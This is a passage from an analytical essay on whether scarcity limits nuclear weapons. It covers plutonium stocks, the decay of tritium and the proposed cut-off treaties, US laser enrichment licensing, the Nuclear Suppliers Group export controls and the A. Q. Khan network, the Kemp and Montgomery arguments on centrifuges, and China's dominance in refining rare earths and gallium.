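Radioactive decay will barely reduce these stocks. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,100 years, which is the time it takes for half of it to decay. About 0.07 per cent decays in 25 years, or some 400 kilograms if all 570 tonnes were plutonium-239. Uranium-235 decays far more slowly, with a half-life of about 700 million years.

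In the last column of the table, IPFM counts material as unavailable if a state produced it outside a weapons programme, or if an agreement or a national declaration says that the state will not use it in weapons. For much of the plutonium, the barrier to weapons use is therefore a promise, as international inspectors or foreign monitors cover only 165 of the 430 tonnes. Civilian stocks in Britain (116.8 tonnes) and France (99.5 tonnes) account for half of the 430, and Japan owns 44.4 tonnes, all of it under safeguards.

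Some of these promises have weakened recently. In October 2025 Russia formally left the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which committed it and the United States to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. IPFM's estimate is for the start of that year, so it still lists 25 tonnes that Russia had pledged under the agreement as unavailable. In May 2025 the United States ended its own programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and it offered the material to industry. France has said that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

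Governments can make fissile material scarce again by destroying it, but this is slow. Russia and the United States took about twenty years to turn the uranium from thousands of Russian warheads into fuel, which American power stations had burned by 2013. Meanwhile, India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material for military use, Israel is believed to be making plutonium, and North Korea can make both plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

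Diplomats have tried for many years to negotiate a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban new production. The treaty would stop the total stock from growing, which matters most in South Asia, but it would not shrink the stocks Russia and the United States already hold, because neither needs to replace what it has.

### Tritium has to be replaced

Tritium is different, because its owners can't keep it. Its half-life is 12.3 years. If *N*₀ is the amount in store when production stops, the amount left after *t* years is

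$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{-t/12.3}$$

Setting *t* to 1 gives a loss of 5.5 per cent in the first year, and the loss in each later year is 5.5 per cent of what remains.

| Years after production stops | Tritium left | Plutonium-239 left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 99.997% |
| 5 | 75% | 99.99% |
| 12.3 | 50% | 99.96% |
| 25 | 24% | 99.93% |
| 50 | 6% | 99.86% |

The same formula shows how much extra tritium a government would have to store to make up for decay. It would need about four times its present requirement to go 25 years without producing more, and nearly seventeen times to go 50 years. A plutonium stockpile meant to last 50 years would need to be hardly any larger than one meant to last one year.

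Tritium is a much stronger candidate than fissile material for self-enforcing scarcity. Once production stops, the stock decays at a rate that no government can change, and any government can calculate the decline in advance.

### The clock on the table

In 1988 the United States unexpectedly lost its source of tritium when the Department of Energy closed all three operable production reactors at its Savannah River plant in South Carolina to make safety modifications and improve operator training. The Los Angeles Times article *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* reported that officials and independent analysts thought the existing supply would sustain an arsenal of about 22,000 weapons until at least 1990.

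That September, J. Carson Mark, a former official of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three co-authors proposed in *Science* that the two superpowers stop producing tritium. If neither replenished its supply, about half the warheads on each side would become ineffective within twelve years. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Facing Huge Outlays to Upgrade A-Arms Plants* quotes them comparing this "tritium factor" to the "clock on the table" in a chess match. Tritium's decay would set a minimum pace for disarmament, which negotiators usually have to argue about.

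The reactor closures made the idea topical. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a workshop that asked whether the superpowers could agree to such a halt and led to a book in 1989. Some argued that the coming shortage threatened the American deterrent, while others saw it as an unplanned chance for an arms control agreement.

The tritium shortage was less urgent than either side supposed, because the government had several ways to stretch its supply. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable* reports that in 1989 independent experts suggested retiring older weapons sooner, delaying new ones, or refilling existing warheads only partly. The government can reuse the tritium from a retired warhead in another.

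In *Awash in Tritium*, Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991) worked out how long this could go on, using public data on production and warhead retirements. They wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed restarting the reactors.

A simplified version of their calculation follows from the decay formula. Suppose a government has just enough tritium for *W*₀ warheads when production stops, and every warhead needs the same amount. It can then support a smaller arsenal of *W* warheads for

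$$t = 12.3 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{W_0}{W}\right)\ \text{years}$$

The United States had 23,400 warheads at the beginning of 1987. Each halving of the arsenal makes the existing tritium last another 12.3 years. With a starting date of mid-1988, this formula gives dates fairly close to those from the fuller model.

| Warheads the United States would keep | Tritium runs short, simple formula | Tritium runs short, Cochran and colleagues |
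|---|---|---|
| 12,000 by 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 6,200 by 2010 | 2012 | 2009 |
| 4,000 by 2010 | 2020 | 2014 |

Their model includes a fixed working stock that does not shrink with the arsenal, which probably explains much of the gap in the lower rows. Keeping a reserve also makes the dates earlier. With 4,000 warheads and a five-year reserve, production would have to resume in 2010 instead of 2014.

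The Department of Energy, by contrast, wanted to restart a reactor in 1991 and build another by about 2000. Cochran and colleagues accused it of inventing the five-year reserve to justify this plan, and recalled that it had wasted billions in the 1980s preparing for a plutonium shortage that never came. They had an interest in that conclusion, but the official dates soon moved their way. By 1996 the arsenal was down to about 10,000 warheads and the department thought it needed a new source by 2011, as IEER's *Tritium* reports. (IEER, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, is an American research group that was also critical of the programme.)

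For several years the United States carried out half of the 1988 proposal by accident, without any treaty. Its arsenal shrank roughly as tritium decay required, but the reductions came from the end of the Cold War and from arms treaties. The tritium supply lasted because the arsenal was shrinking. Nothing in this record shows that decay forced a government to give up a warhead it wanted to keep.

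When tritium's decay might have begun to limit the American arsenal, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson chose to produce more of it in commercial power reactors, partly because this needed no large capital expenditure. Those reactors are now a fixed part of weapons planning. In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to re-establish domestic uranium enrichment. It expected to run out of American uranium to fuel the reactors, as von Hippel and Weiner describe in *No Rush to Enrich* (2019). The NNSA first said that it would need new supplies by 2027, then found enough material elsewhere to postpone the date until at least 2038.

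The requirement for American uranium comes from law and policy. The US government holds that it may not use uranium imported under peaceful-use agreements to make material for weapons. Much more reactor fuel exists than the government considers itself free to use.

The tritium infrastructure is still growing. Scheber (2025), writing in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* in October, urged the government to complete a new Tritium Finishing Facility at Savannah River more quickly.

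### A treaty to let tritium run out

In 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published an essay that revived the idea of 1988 and argued for a tritium cut-off treaty. The essay responded to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was about to enter into force although no nuclear-armed state had signed it. It suggested that those states might accept a tritium ban because they would not have to disarm at once.

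A fissile cut-off would leave existing stocks unchanged, whereas a tritium cut-off would start to reduce usable arsenals from the first day. In the early years, governments could supply most warheads from reserves. Later they would have to choose which warheads to keep, and would find it harder to justify expensive new missiles and submarines. By the essay's estimate, three-quarters of the weapons that use tritium would be gone after 25 years. All the parties' arsenals would shrink at the same rate, and any party could monitor how the treaty was working and leave if dissatisfied.

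The verification plan would first require states to agree to treat tritium as a weapon-usable material, which it is not under present definitions. The IAEA would then keep accounts of legal stocks, much as it does for uranium and plutonium, although inspectors would need new equipment and training. Civilian demand comes from uses such as illuminated signs, medical procedures and tracers, and is small enough to monitor without great expense.

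The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has a worldwide network of stations that sample the air for radioactive substances. The essay proposes adding tritium detectors to these stations to help detect secret tritium production. Making tritium in a power reactor under safeguards would also be distinctive enough for inspectors to investigate.

This is a serious plan, and decay helps it, though the essay mentions this only briefly. A government that hides some plutonium before a ban has succeeded for good, but one that hides tritium has to keep making more, which gives inspectors repeated chances to discover the violation. The essay goes too far in saying that a secret stockpile would be pointless, because hiding a second full supply would give a government 12.3 years, a long time in politics.

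Detecting tritium in air samples would not by itself prove a violation, because ordinary reactors and the plants that process used fuel also release some. The most important reactors to watch would be in nuclear-armed states, where the IAEA has much less access than elsewhere. Fusion power would create a large civilian use for tritium if it arrives, which the essay predicted would take many more decades.

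A deeper objection is that the production ban needs enforcement like any other rule. Decay will shrink the existing stock of tritium, but it doesn't stop anyone from making more. The temptation to cheat would also grow with time. Suppose two countries start with equal arsenals and one secretly replaces the tritium it loses. After 25 years, it could maintain about four times as many warheads as the other. Decay sets a cost floor because a government must keep paying for tritium to maintain its arsenal, but only inspectors and the threat of consequences can stop it from doing so.

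The ban also wouldn't affect weapons that don't use tritium. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, but the first bombs worked without tritium. According to SIPRI's essay, India and Pakistan may have such weapons too, and would be the hardest states to persuade. The essay's view that modern warheads are militarily useless without tritium may be right, but a government under the ban would still have its plutonium and enriched uranium, and could choose to build heavier or less powerful weapons that don't need tritium.

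The essay cites nuclear testing as an encouraging precedent, because the major powers stopped it even though the treaty banning it has never entered into force. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since a government that stops testing keeps its warheads and loses only some opportunities to develop new ones. Giving up tritium would gradually deprive it of the use of its existing warheads, which is the purpose of the proposal and the main reason to expect resistance. States have not negotiated a tritium cut-off, and the American investments since then make one look less likely.

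### Can a new technology lower a physical limit?

Separating uranium-235 can become cheaper even though its share of natural uranium is fixed. In 2010 the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen wrote in *Nature* that enrichment had become exponentially more efficient over sixty years. They feared that the trend would lead to cheap plants too small for satellites to find. They were writing about laser enrichment, which the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), then a subsidiary of GE Hitachi, wanted to use the method in North Carolina.

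They argued that the public would get little in return for this risk. The size of the nuclear industry depends mainly on capital costs and regulation, so cheaper enrichment would hardly affect it. In a later article, Slakey and Cohen made several assumptions that favoured the new technology and still found that an average household would save at most 45 cents a month on electricity.

The Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, broadly agreed that consumers would gain little. Enrichment accounts for no more than about 5 per cent of the cost of electricity, and since the most expensive supplier sets the price, a cheaper producer would keep most of the gain. But it called the risks, including the spread of nuclear weapons, "extremely hard to evaluate". That uncertainty affects both sides of the dispute, including Slakey and Cohen, who could quantify the benefit but not the danger.

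In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, to make every applicant for an enrichment licence assess how its plant might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The society complained that the existing procedure scattered the relevant questions across an application and that nobody ever put the answers together. Nearly all of the 2,389 people and groups who commented supported the petition, mostly with identical emails.

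The NRC refused and gave its reasons in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). It argued that a company's assessment would be worth little because the company has no access to secret intelligence, and that the State Department and other agencies were better placed to judge. Those agencies had already assessed this technology in 1999, before allowing its transfer from Australia. The NRC also pointed to its own rules on guarding material, protecting secrets and controlling exports, and said it knew of no enrichment technology too small or efficient to detect.

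The first reply is persuasive, since a company is a poor judge of foreign governments and has an obvious interest in the answer. The reply about detection is much weaker, because the NRC's example was the planned commercial plant, which would be large and conspicuous. The physicists were worried that somebody else might use the same technology to build a plant in secret, and that plant could be smaller because it would not have to supply a commercial market.

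The petition also warned that commercial success could attract governments that wanted weapons. The NRC replied that it does not consider whether a licence might demonstrate that a technology works. This omission was important because knowing that a technology works considerably helps anyone trying to develop it, as the Soviet bomb programme had found. Responsibility for that danger lay with the agencies that had approved the technology eleven years before the petition, when it was far from commercial use.

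APS (2013) called the decision unfortunate and said the new rule would have raised the barrier to proliferation immediately. As a concession, the commissioners used the memo approving the refusal, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2013), to tell their staff to check periodically whether the rules could handle unfamiliar enrichment technologies.

By then the NRC had already licensed GLE's North Carolina plant, in September 2012, but GLE never built it. Low uranium prices stalled the project, according to *SILEX*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the NRC, GLE gave up the licence in January 2021, when Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco took over the business. For most of a decade, market conditions provided the restraint that the physicists had wanted from the regulator, but that kind of restraint lasts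 only until prices change.

Prices and politics did change. The United States now imports more than 70 per cent of its enriched uranium and wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, a benefit that wouldn't show up in household bills. GLE completed a large demonstration in 2025 and applied to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would first recover usable uranium from the depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment, which the government stores next to the site.

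The NRC (2026) granted the licence on 30 November 2026 after a 16-month review, two months ahead of schedule. It was the first licence for a new commercial enrichment plant in the United States in more than a decade. GLE has begun preparing the site but has not yet made a final investment decision, so the world still has no commercial laser enrichment plant.

The main public challenge that year was about other matters. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, questioned whether the government could legally sell the depleted uranium and whether the regulator had properly examined the local environmental effects. In July a licensing panel denied the group a hearing because it had not shown that the plant would harm any of its members. The group appealed in August, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process*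 (2026).

Laser enrichment remains a proliferation concern. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that laser plants could be easier to hide than centrifuge plants and use less electricity. Lasers also have many uses in medicine, research and manufacturing, so a suspicious purchase is harder to recognise. A secret programme would still be difficult and need highly specialised expertise, but the article concludes that the technology "would certainly lower the barrier for a motivated actor".

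According to CSIS, the barrier remains prohibitive for terrorist groups because they could not handle the materials or run the equipment. The concern is states that already have advanced industries, and perhaps nuclear programmes. Even those states would need uranium in the chemical form that existing plants use, which the IAEA already monitors. Independent evidence for GLE's efficiency claims is also limited.

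Cheaper separation would lower *p*, the natural part of a state's costs. If the plants were also harder to find, a state would be less likely to get caught, which would lower *t*, the part that law and enforcement add. NTI and CSIS recommend raising *t* again with broader inspections and tighter export controls on specialised laser equipment. Restraint would then depend more on law at a step where physics had provided much of it. Controls would probably also be harder to apply, because so many buyers have legitimate uses for lasers.

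CSIS also wants governments to support a comprehensive public assessment of the risks, since much of the debate still relies on outdated studies of earlier laser methods. The physicists asked for something similar in 2010, but they wanted each applicant to be required to write its own assessment.

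## Are special alloys scarce by nature, or by skill and export controls?

Some parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium must withstand great stress, so governments control exports of certain high-strength aluminium alloys, steels and fibres. None of these materials depends on a rare element. Aluminium, iron and nickel are traded by the million tonnes, and manufacturers make carbon fibre from ordinary petrochemicals.

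The finished materials cost far more than their ingredients because relatively few firms can make them to a reliable standard. Most customers are harmless, such as aircraft manufacturers. By the lapse test, the scarcity is therefore industrial for anyone who must make the material and regulatory for anyone the law bars from buying it. Nature contributes almost nothing. How long the scarcity lasts depends on how many countries learn to make the materials and how many of those refuse suspicious customers.

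### Who writes the lists

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on common rules. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 participating governments. It has no treaty, secretariat or general budget. Japanese diplomats in Vienna keep its records, the United States runs its information system and Germany hosts its website. The group decides by consensus, so any participant can block a change.

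The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. The first is called the Trigger List because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The alloys and fibres are on the second list.

| | Trigger List (1978) | Dual-Use List (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Nuclear material, and equipment designed or prepared specially for nuclear use | Goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses |
| What the buyer's side provides | Government assurances of peaceful use, protection against theft and, in states without nuclear weapons, safeguards on all nuclear activities | A statement of the use and location, and a promise not to use the goods for a forbidden purpose |
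| What the exporting government judges | Whether the sale would contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons | Whether there is an unacceptable risk of misuse |
| Checks after delivery | IAEA safeguards | Up to the exporting government |

The group created the second list after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq had been buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build equipment that was on the first list.

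Before adding a dual-use item, participants ask whether governments seeking weapons have tried to get it, and whether controlling it is feasible and useful. They also consider the number of suppliers and the size of ordinary demand. These criteria favour goods that are already industrially scarce, because listing an alloy that a hundred countries made would create a lot of paperwork and stop few buyers. The list therefore also goes out of date as manufacturing spreads. A three-year review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments, according to the group's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

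An exporter applies for a licence to its own government, which decides under its own laws. The group itself never grants or refuses licences. A government that refuses a dual-use sale notifies the others, and they agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a company that obeyed a refusal would lose the order to a foreign competitor.

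In 2004 the group also adopted a "catch-all" rule, under which governments should require a licence even for unlisted goods if the buyer may want them for a nuclear weapons programme. Germany had applied the same principle in 2003, when it stopped a shipment of aluminium tubing to North Korea. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005), a study for an American research institute, reports that the tubing was not on the list but German officials concluded that it was for centrifuges.

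Refusals are rare, and according to the group, nearly all have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The amount that law adds to the price, *t*, is therefore tiny for an aircraft manufacturer but very large for a handful of governments. Most of the system's effort goes into telling these two kinds of buyer apart, and the system is weakest after the goods have left. Blackford notes that as of 2000, only the United States regularly checked on dual-use goods after delivery.

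### Suppliers outside the group

In October 2003 a search of a ship bound for Libya turned up thousands of aluminium centrifuge parts. A Malaysian engineering firm had made them for a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had taken centrifuge plans from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

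Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its police concluded that the firm had broken no Malaysian law. They added that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Malaysia had signed, doesn't mention centrifuge parts. Blackford considers this defence plausible, since the treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material but doesn't list what that includes. At the time, Malaysia had not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would have required it to report the shipment.

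The firm's contract covered about 15 per cent of the components that the network planned to send to Libya, although nobody had thought of Malaysia as a major nuclear supplier. The industrial skill had spread beyond the group's members, and the law did not yet account for this.

Admitting more countries is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, existing participants must unanimously approve each invitation, and the newcomer must accept both sets of rules in full. Some countries don't want to join. Malaysia had long criticised the group as discriminatory, a common view among developing countries that had no part in writing the rules. Each new participant also gets a veto over future changes. A government can instead declare that it will follow the rules without joining, but then it has no say in them, and the group doesn't check whether it complies.

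The UN Security Council tried to close the gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls. This bound Pakistan, which had signed neither the NPT nor any export control arrangement. But the resolution doesn't specify which goods to control, and it focuses on keeping weapons from terrorists and other private groups, whereas Khan's customers were governments. Blackford also points out that nobody can show that a country's controls are inadequate until something has got through.

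In 2008 the group made an exception for India, whose nuclear explosion had led to the group's creation. It allowed sales to India's civilian nuclear facilities under safeguards, although India has never signed the NPT. In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, tightened its export controls and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. India has since asked to join the group. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reports that the participants left the question open that June, and Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026) reports that India was still gathering support ten years later.

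There were good arguments for the exception, which encouraged India to open more of its industry to inspection. But the rules on who could buy changed because governments changed their minds about India, not because any metal had become easier to make.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

All of this work assumes that a country seeking nuclear weapons has to import something. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, disputes this for centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover.

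Kemp thinks the premise was sound when the United States adopted it in the 1950s, because the tools for building nuclear weapons were then the best that industry had. The requirements have hardly changed since, while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the article, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

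His evidence comes from the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes and from interviews he and his colleagues conducted with technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret studies in which the American and British governments had considered how hard it would be for others to build a centrifuge.

Accounts of his count differ slightly, but both put the share at about two-thirds. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of 21 programmes succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of 20 countries managed without outside help.

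If Kemp is right, at least one route to enriched uranium does not need the controlled materials, including special alloys, though every route needs uranium. Tighter export controls would then make the imported machine more expensive without raising the cost of that route.

Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. If inspectors could reliably find such plants, it would be less worrying that many countries could build them. He concludes that institutions built around technology will be inadequate, and that governments have to work on the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

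The historical record is good evidence that import controls were not what stopped a country like Sweden or Italy, both of which developed centrifuges. It is weaker evidence about "nearly all states", because countries that started a centrifuge programme were probably more capable than those that never tried, and programme directors have some reason to play down the help they received. The secret government studies are valuable because the people who wrote them had no national achievement to defend. A country with a working centrifuge would still need to build a plant with enough of them to supply a weapon.

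Kemp himself makes an exception for governments that don't know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions couldn't run one. He expects the same weakness to stop a small number of future programmes, and accepts that export controls can add to their difficulties. Despite his paper's sweeping title, he also wants to keep the controls because they limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other ways to make fissile material.

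Libya had money and a willing seller but lacked people who could organise the work. That scarcity is industrial, but customs enforcement cannot maintain it, and an embargoed government cannot easily overcome it with money.

### Why Iran and Libya went to Khan

Many specialists read the history differently. A Carnegie event (2010) with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had each just written a book on the nuclear trade, started from the premise that states and other groups seeking nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes without help from other states, companies or smuggling networks.

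This can be consistent with Kemp's count, because the two describe different groups of countries. Many of the countries that developed centrifuges independently never built a weapon, while several countries that wanted one used somebody else's technology. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the physicist James Acton names Iran, Pakistan and North Korea as operators of centrifuges based on stolen Urenco technology, with Brazil and India as possible cases. So Kemp has shown that capable countries could develop centrifuges alone, but the countries that caused the most concern often didn't try to.

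Blackford sees Iran and Libya's decision to buy from Khan as a sign that export controls were at least partly working, since otherwise they might have bought their equipment openly from established suppliers. He adds that the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel). That claim is too broad, since Acton records that Russia sold enrichment technology to China and that France supplied Japan with a large reprocessing plant. But China already had nuclear weapons and Japan was trusted to accept safeguards, and neither was true of Iran or Libya.

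Blackford shows that the open market was closed to Iran and Libya, but not that they needed to buy from anyone. They may have gone to Khan because they doubted their own engineers, or because a ready-made programme looked quicker. Blackford also doesn't claim that export controls clearly succeeded. Both countries were under ordinary IAEA safeguards, and he thinks both came close to acquiring production-scale enrichment plants before the world found out.

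Acton's own defence of controls is about cost. He expects more countries to become able to develop nuclear technology without imports, but estimates that enriching uranium on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, whether a country does all the work itself or uses stolen designs and parts. When he wrote, about 110 states could make some of the dual-use components of nuclear facilities, but only 14 operated enrichment plants.

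That price would rule out almost any private group, but not a government that can afford a few modern fighter aircraft, and Kemp writes about governments. The gap between 110 and 14 is also hard to interpret, because it includes countries that couldn't build a plant, saw no reason to, or found it cheaper to buy fuel. Controls may explain part of the gap, but Acton's figures don't show how much.

### A shortcut that took longer

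The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that earlier waves of technology did not lead to runaway proliferation, so people should be sceptical of predictions that the next one will. He distinguishes four stages: a country gets access to a technology, puts it to use, and fits it into its existing programme, while other governments try to contain the result. Problems arise at each stage. For instance, a blueprint doesn't include tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire by practice and can't fully write down.

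His main example is Khan's network, which he chose because it should be the hardest case for his argument. The network offered everything from plans to parts to governments that badly wanted them. Yet the plans Khan had stolen were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had abandoned the design before he took it. Khan's customers got no explanation of the designers' choices, and some of the parts were used or broken. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

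Buying from the network also exposed the buyers. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow the parts on the intercepted ship from the factory. The network's collapse revealed much about its customers' programmes. Knowledge of the shared technology later helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's centrifuges. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges through Khan slowed proliferation overall.

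North Korea fits the argument less well. It chose a better centrifuge design than Iran and Libya did and was probably making its own parts by 2009. Montgomery correctly answers that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not hasten it. But he grants that the centrifuges have no doubt enlarged North Korea's stockpile.

Montgomery takes one of his figures from Kemp. Pakistan took six years to complete the centrifuge design based on Khan's plans, while countries that developed basic machines on their own took an average of two. Montgomery rightly sees this as evidence that imported technology can work out badly for the buyer. It also supports Kemp, because the countries that did without imports were faster. Those countries probably had better engineers to begin with, which may explain part of the gap, but export controls can hardly be credited with a delay that came from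 using foreign plans.

Montgomery's case therefore depends partly on buyers continuing to make a mistake. The network slowed them because they lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted a quick result, and it led to their discovery because they bought abroad. His evidence shows that controls and intelligence work well against such governments, but it shows much less about a government that relies on its own industry.

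Even when a buyer orders abroad, the order can be misleading. North Korea's order of aluminium tubes was a sound warning, and samples it later gave the United States carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq also ordered aluminium tubes, which American officials presented as evidence of a nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion, but the tubes were for rockets. An order for an alloy with many ordinary uses is more likely to have an innocent purpose than an order for nuclear equipment, so a suspicious order justifies further investigation but proves little by itself.

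Nuclear weapons have plainly spread very slowly, but that fits both Montgomery's explanation and Kemp's. Few countries will build weapons if the technology is hard to absorb, or if it is easy to absorb but most governments don't want weapons. Montgomery quotes the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who observed that the gap between the number of countries able to build nuclear weapons and the number that have them keeps growing, as Kemp would expect. Montgomery himself attributes the restraint of Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany largely to a lack of clear motivation.

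He is more persuasive about how governments react. Iraq's programme led to the Dual-Use List, and further controls followed the exposure of Khan. Montgomery expects governments to tighten controls again if a new technology lowers the barrier, so he doubts that 3D printing or artificial intelligence will change much overall. Printing strong metal parts takes specialised machines, practised operators and powders that are sometimes controlled already. He expects AI to speed up the design of components but also to help analysts find hidden sites. The AI part of his forecast is the least secure, because the studies he relies on date mostly from 2020 and 2021 and AI systems have become far more capable since.

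Repairs also come after somebody has noticed a failure. Iraq's programme came to light because Iraq lost a war, and Khan's network because spies had infiltrated it. Montgomery raises another difficulty that applies to special alloys. Refusing to sell a material may show other governments that it is valuable and encourage them to learn to make it, whereas selling it can keep them dependent on a supplier who can watch how they use it. A strict export policy could therefore reduce the industrial scarcity it depends on.

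### If restraint has to come from politics

Kemp wants governments to reduce the security threats that make nuclear weapons attractive, and to strengthen the norm against them so that leaders who seek them earn contempt instead of prestige. He points out that most countries able to build nuclear weapons have not done so, mainly, he argues, because it would put their trade and alliances at risk. He cites chemical weapons as a precedent for a stronger norm, saying that the few leaders who built them became outcasts and eventually lost power. He leaves out the United States, which kept one of the world's largest chemical arsenals for decades without becoming an outcast or losing power.

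Jenkins offers better evidence in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Almost every country has joined it, and he counts only nine that are known or suspected to have carried on secret nuclear activities after joining. He writes that all but Iraq and Syria gave these up well short of a weapon. The count seems to overlook North Korea, which joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then built a bomb. Even so, the record is impressive for a treaty that many people expected to fail. But export controls and inspections were in force for most of the same period, so we can't tell from the treaty's record what politics alone would have achieved.

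The disagreement had practical importance in 2014, when the United States, five other powers and Iran were negotiating over Iran's 19,000 centrifuges. Jenkins asked whether it was worth insisting on a drastic cut if technology restrictions could never be more than a hurdle. The negotiators evidently thought a hurdle was worth having. Their 2015 agreement limited the number of centrifuges and set up a supervised channel for Iran's nuclear purchases, in exchange for sanctions relief. It was meant to change both Iran's motives and its means, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran then exceeded the limits.

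Political restraint can lapse as quickly as a law. Kemp worried in 2014 that the uprisings in the Arab world and the conflict in Ukraine would make governments reconsider doing without nuclear weapons. Libya had given up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew its leader with the help of Western air power. North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya that year as a reason not to give up its own programme.

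## Can a limit rest on metals and chips that only a few countries can make?

Many countries can make the special alloys that centrifuges need, so refusing to sell them works only if most suppliers take part. For some other inputs, firms in one country, or a few firms in allied countries, do nearly all the difficult processing. China can therefore cut off buyers of several metals almost by itself, and the United States, with some help from its allies, can do much the same for the chips used to train AI models. Both governments have used this power repeatedly since 2022.

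Manufacturers use the metals in motors, lasers, radar and electronics. The metals are not the decisive input for any catastrophic weapon, but they have market prices, so it is easier to see than with most inputs what happens when a dominant supplier stops selling.

### Common metals and few refineries

The 17 rare earth metals are not especially rare in the earth's crust. USGS's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information* puts cerium, the most common, at 60 parts per million, about twenty times as much as uranium. Even the scarcest, thulium and lutetium, reach about 0.5 parts per million. The crust also has, on average, roughly 19 parts per million of gallium, more than it has of lead, and about 1.5 of germanium.

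Geology still matters a little, because deposits rich enough to mine are less common for rare earths than for most minerals (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). The harder problem comes after mining. Rare earths occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and difficult. *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, a study by the International Energy Agency (IEA, a different body from the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites), gives China's share of each stage of production in 2024 for the rare earths used in magnets.

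| Stage | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining | 60% |
| Refining | 91% |
| Finished magnets | 94% |

China's share of magnet production was only about 50 per cent in 2005, so its dominance there is fairly recent.

Gallium and germanium are by-products. Nobody mines gallium alone, because it occurs only in traces in the ores of other metals, mainly bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains an average of 50 parts per million of gallium, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), so a tonne holds about 50 grams, worth $29 at the average price American importers paid in 2025. Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and some coal deposits.

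The IEA explains that the supply of by-products responds weakly to their price because refiners decide how much ore to process based on the market for the main metal, such as aluminium or zinc. Gallium production is still far below the limit set by the amount of ore processed. The world mines over 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which must contain around 20,000 tonnes of gallium, but producers recovered only about 900 tonnes in 2025. Most refineries lack the equipment to extract it.

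China produced 99 per cent of the world's newly extracted gallium that year. The United States had stopped extracting it in 1987, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped between 2013 and 2016. China can make about 1,600 tonnes a year, far more than the world buys, and any new producer has to take that spare capacity into account.

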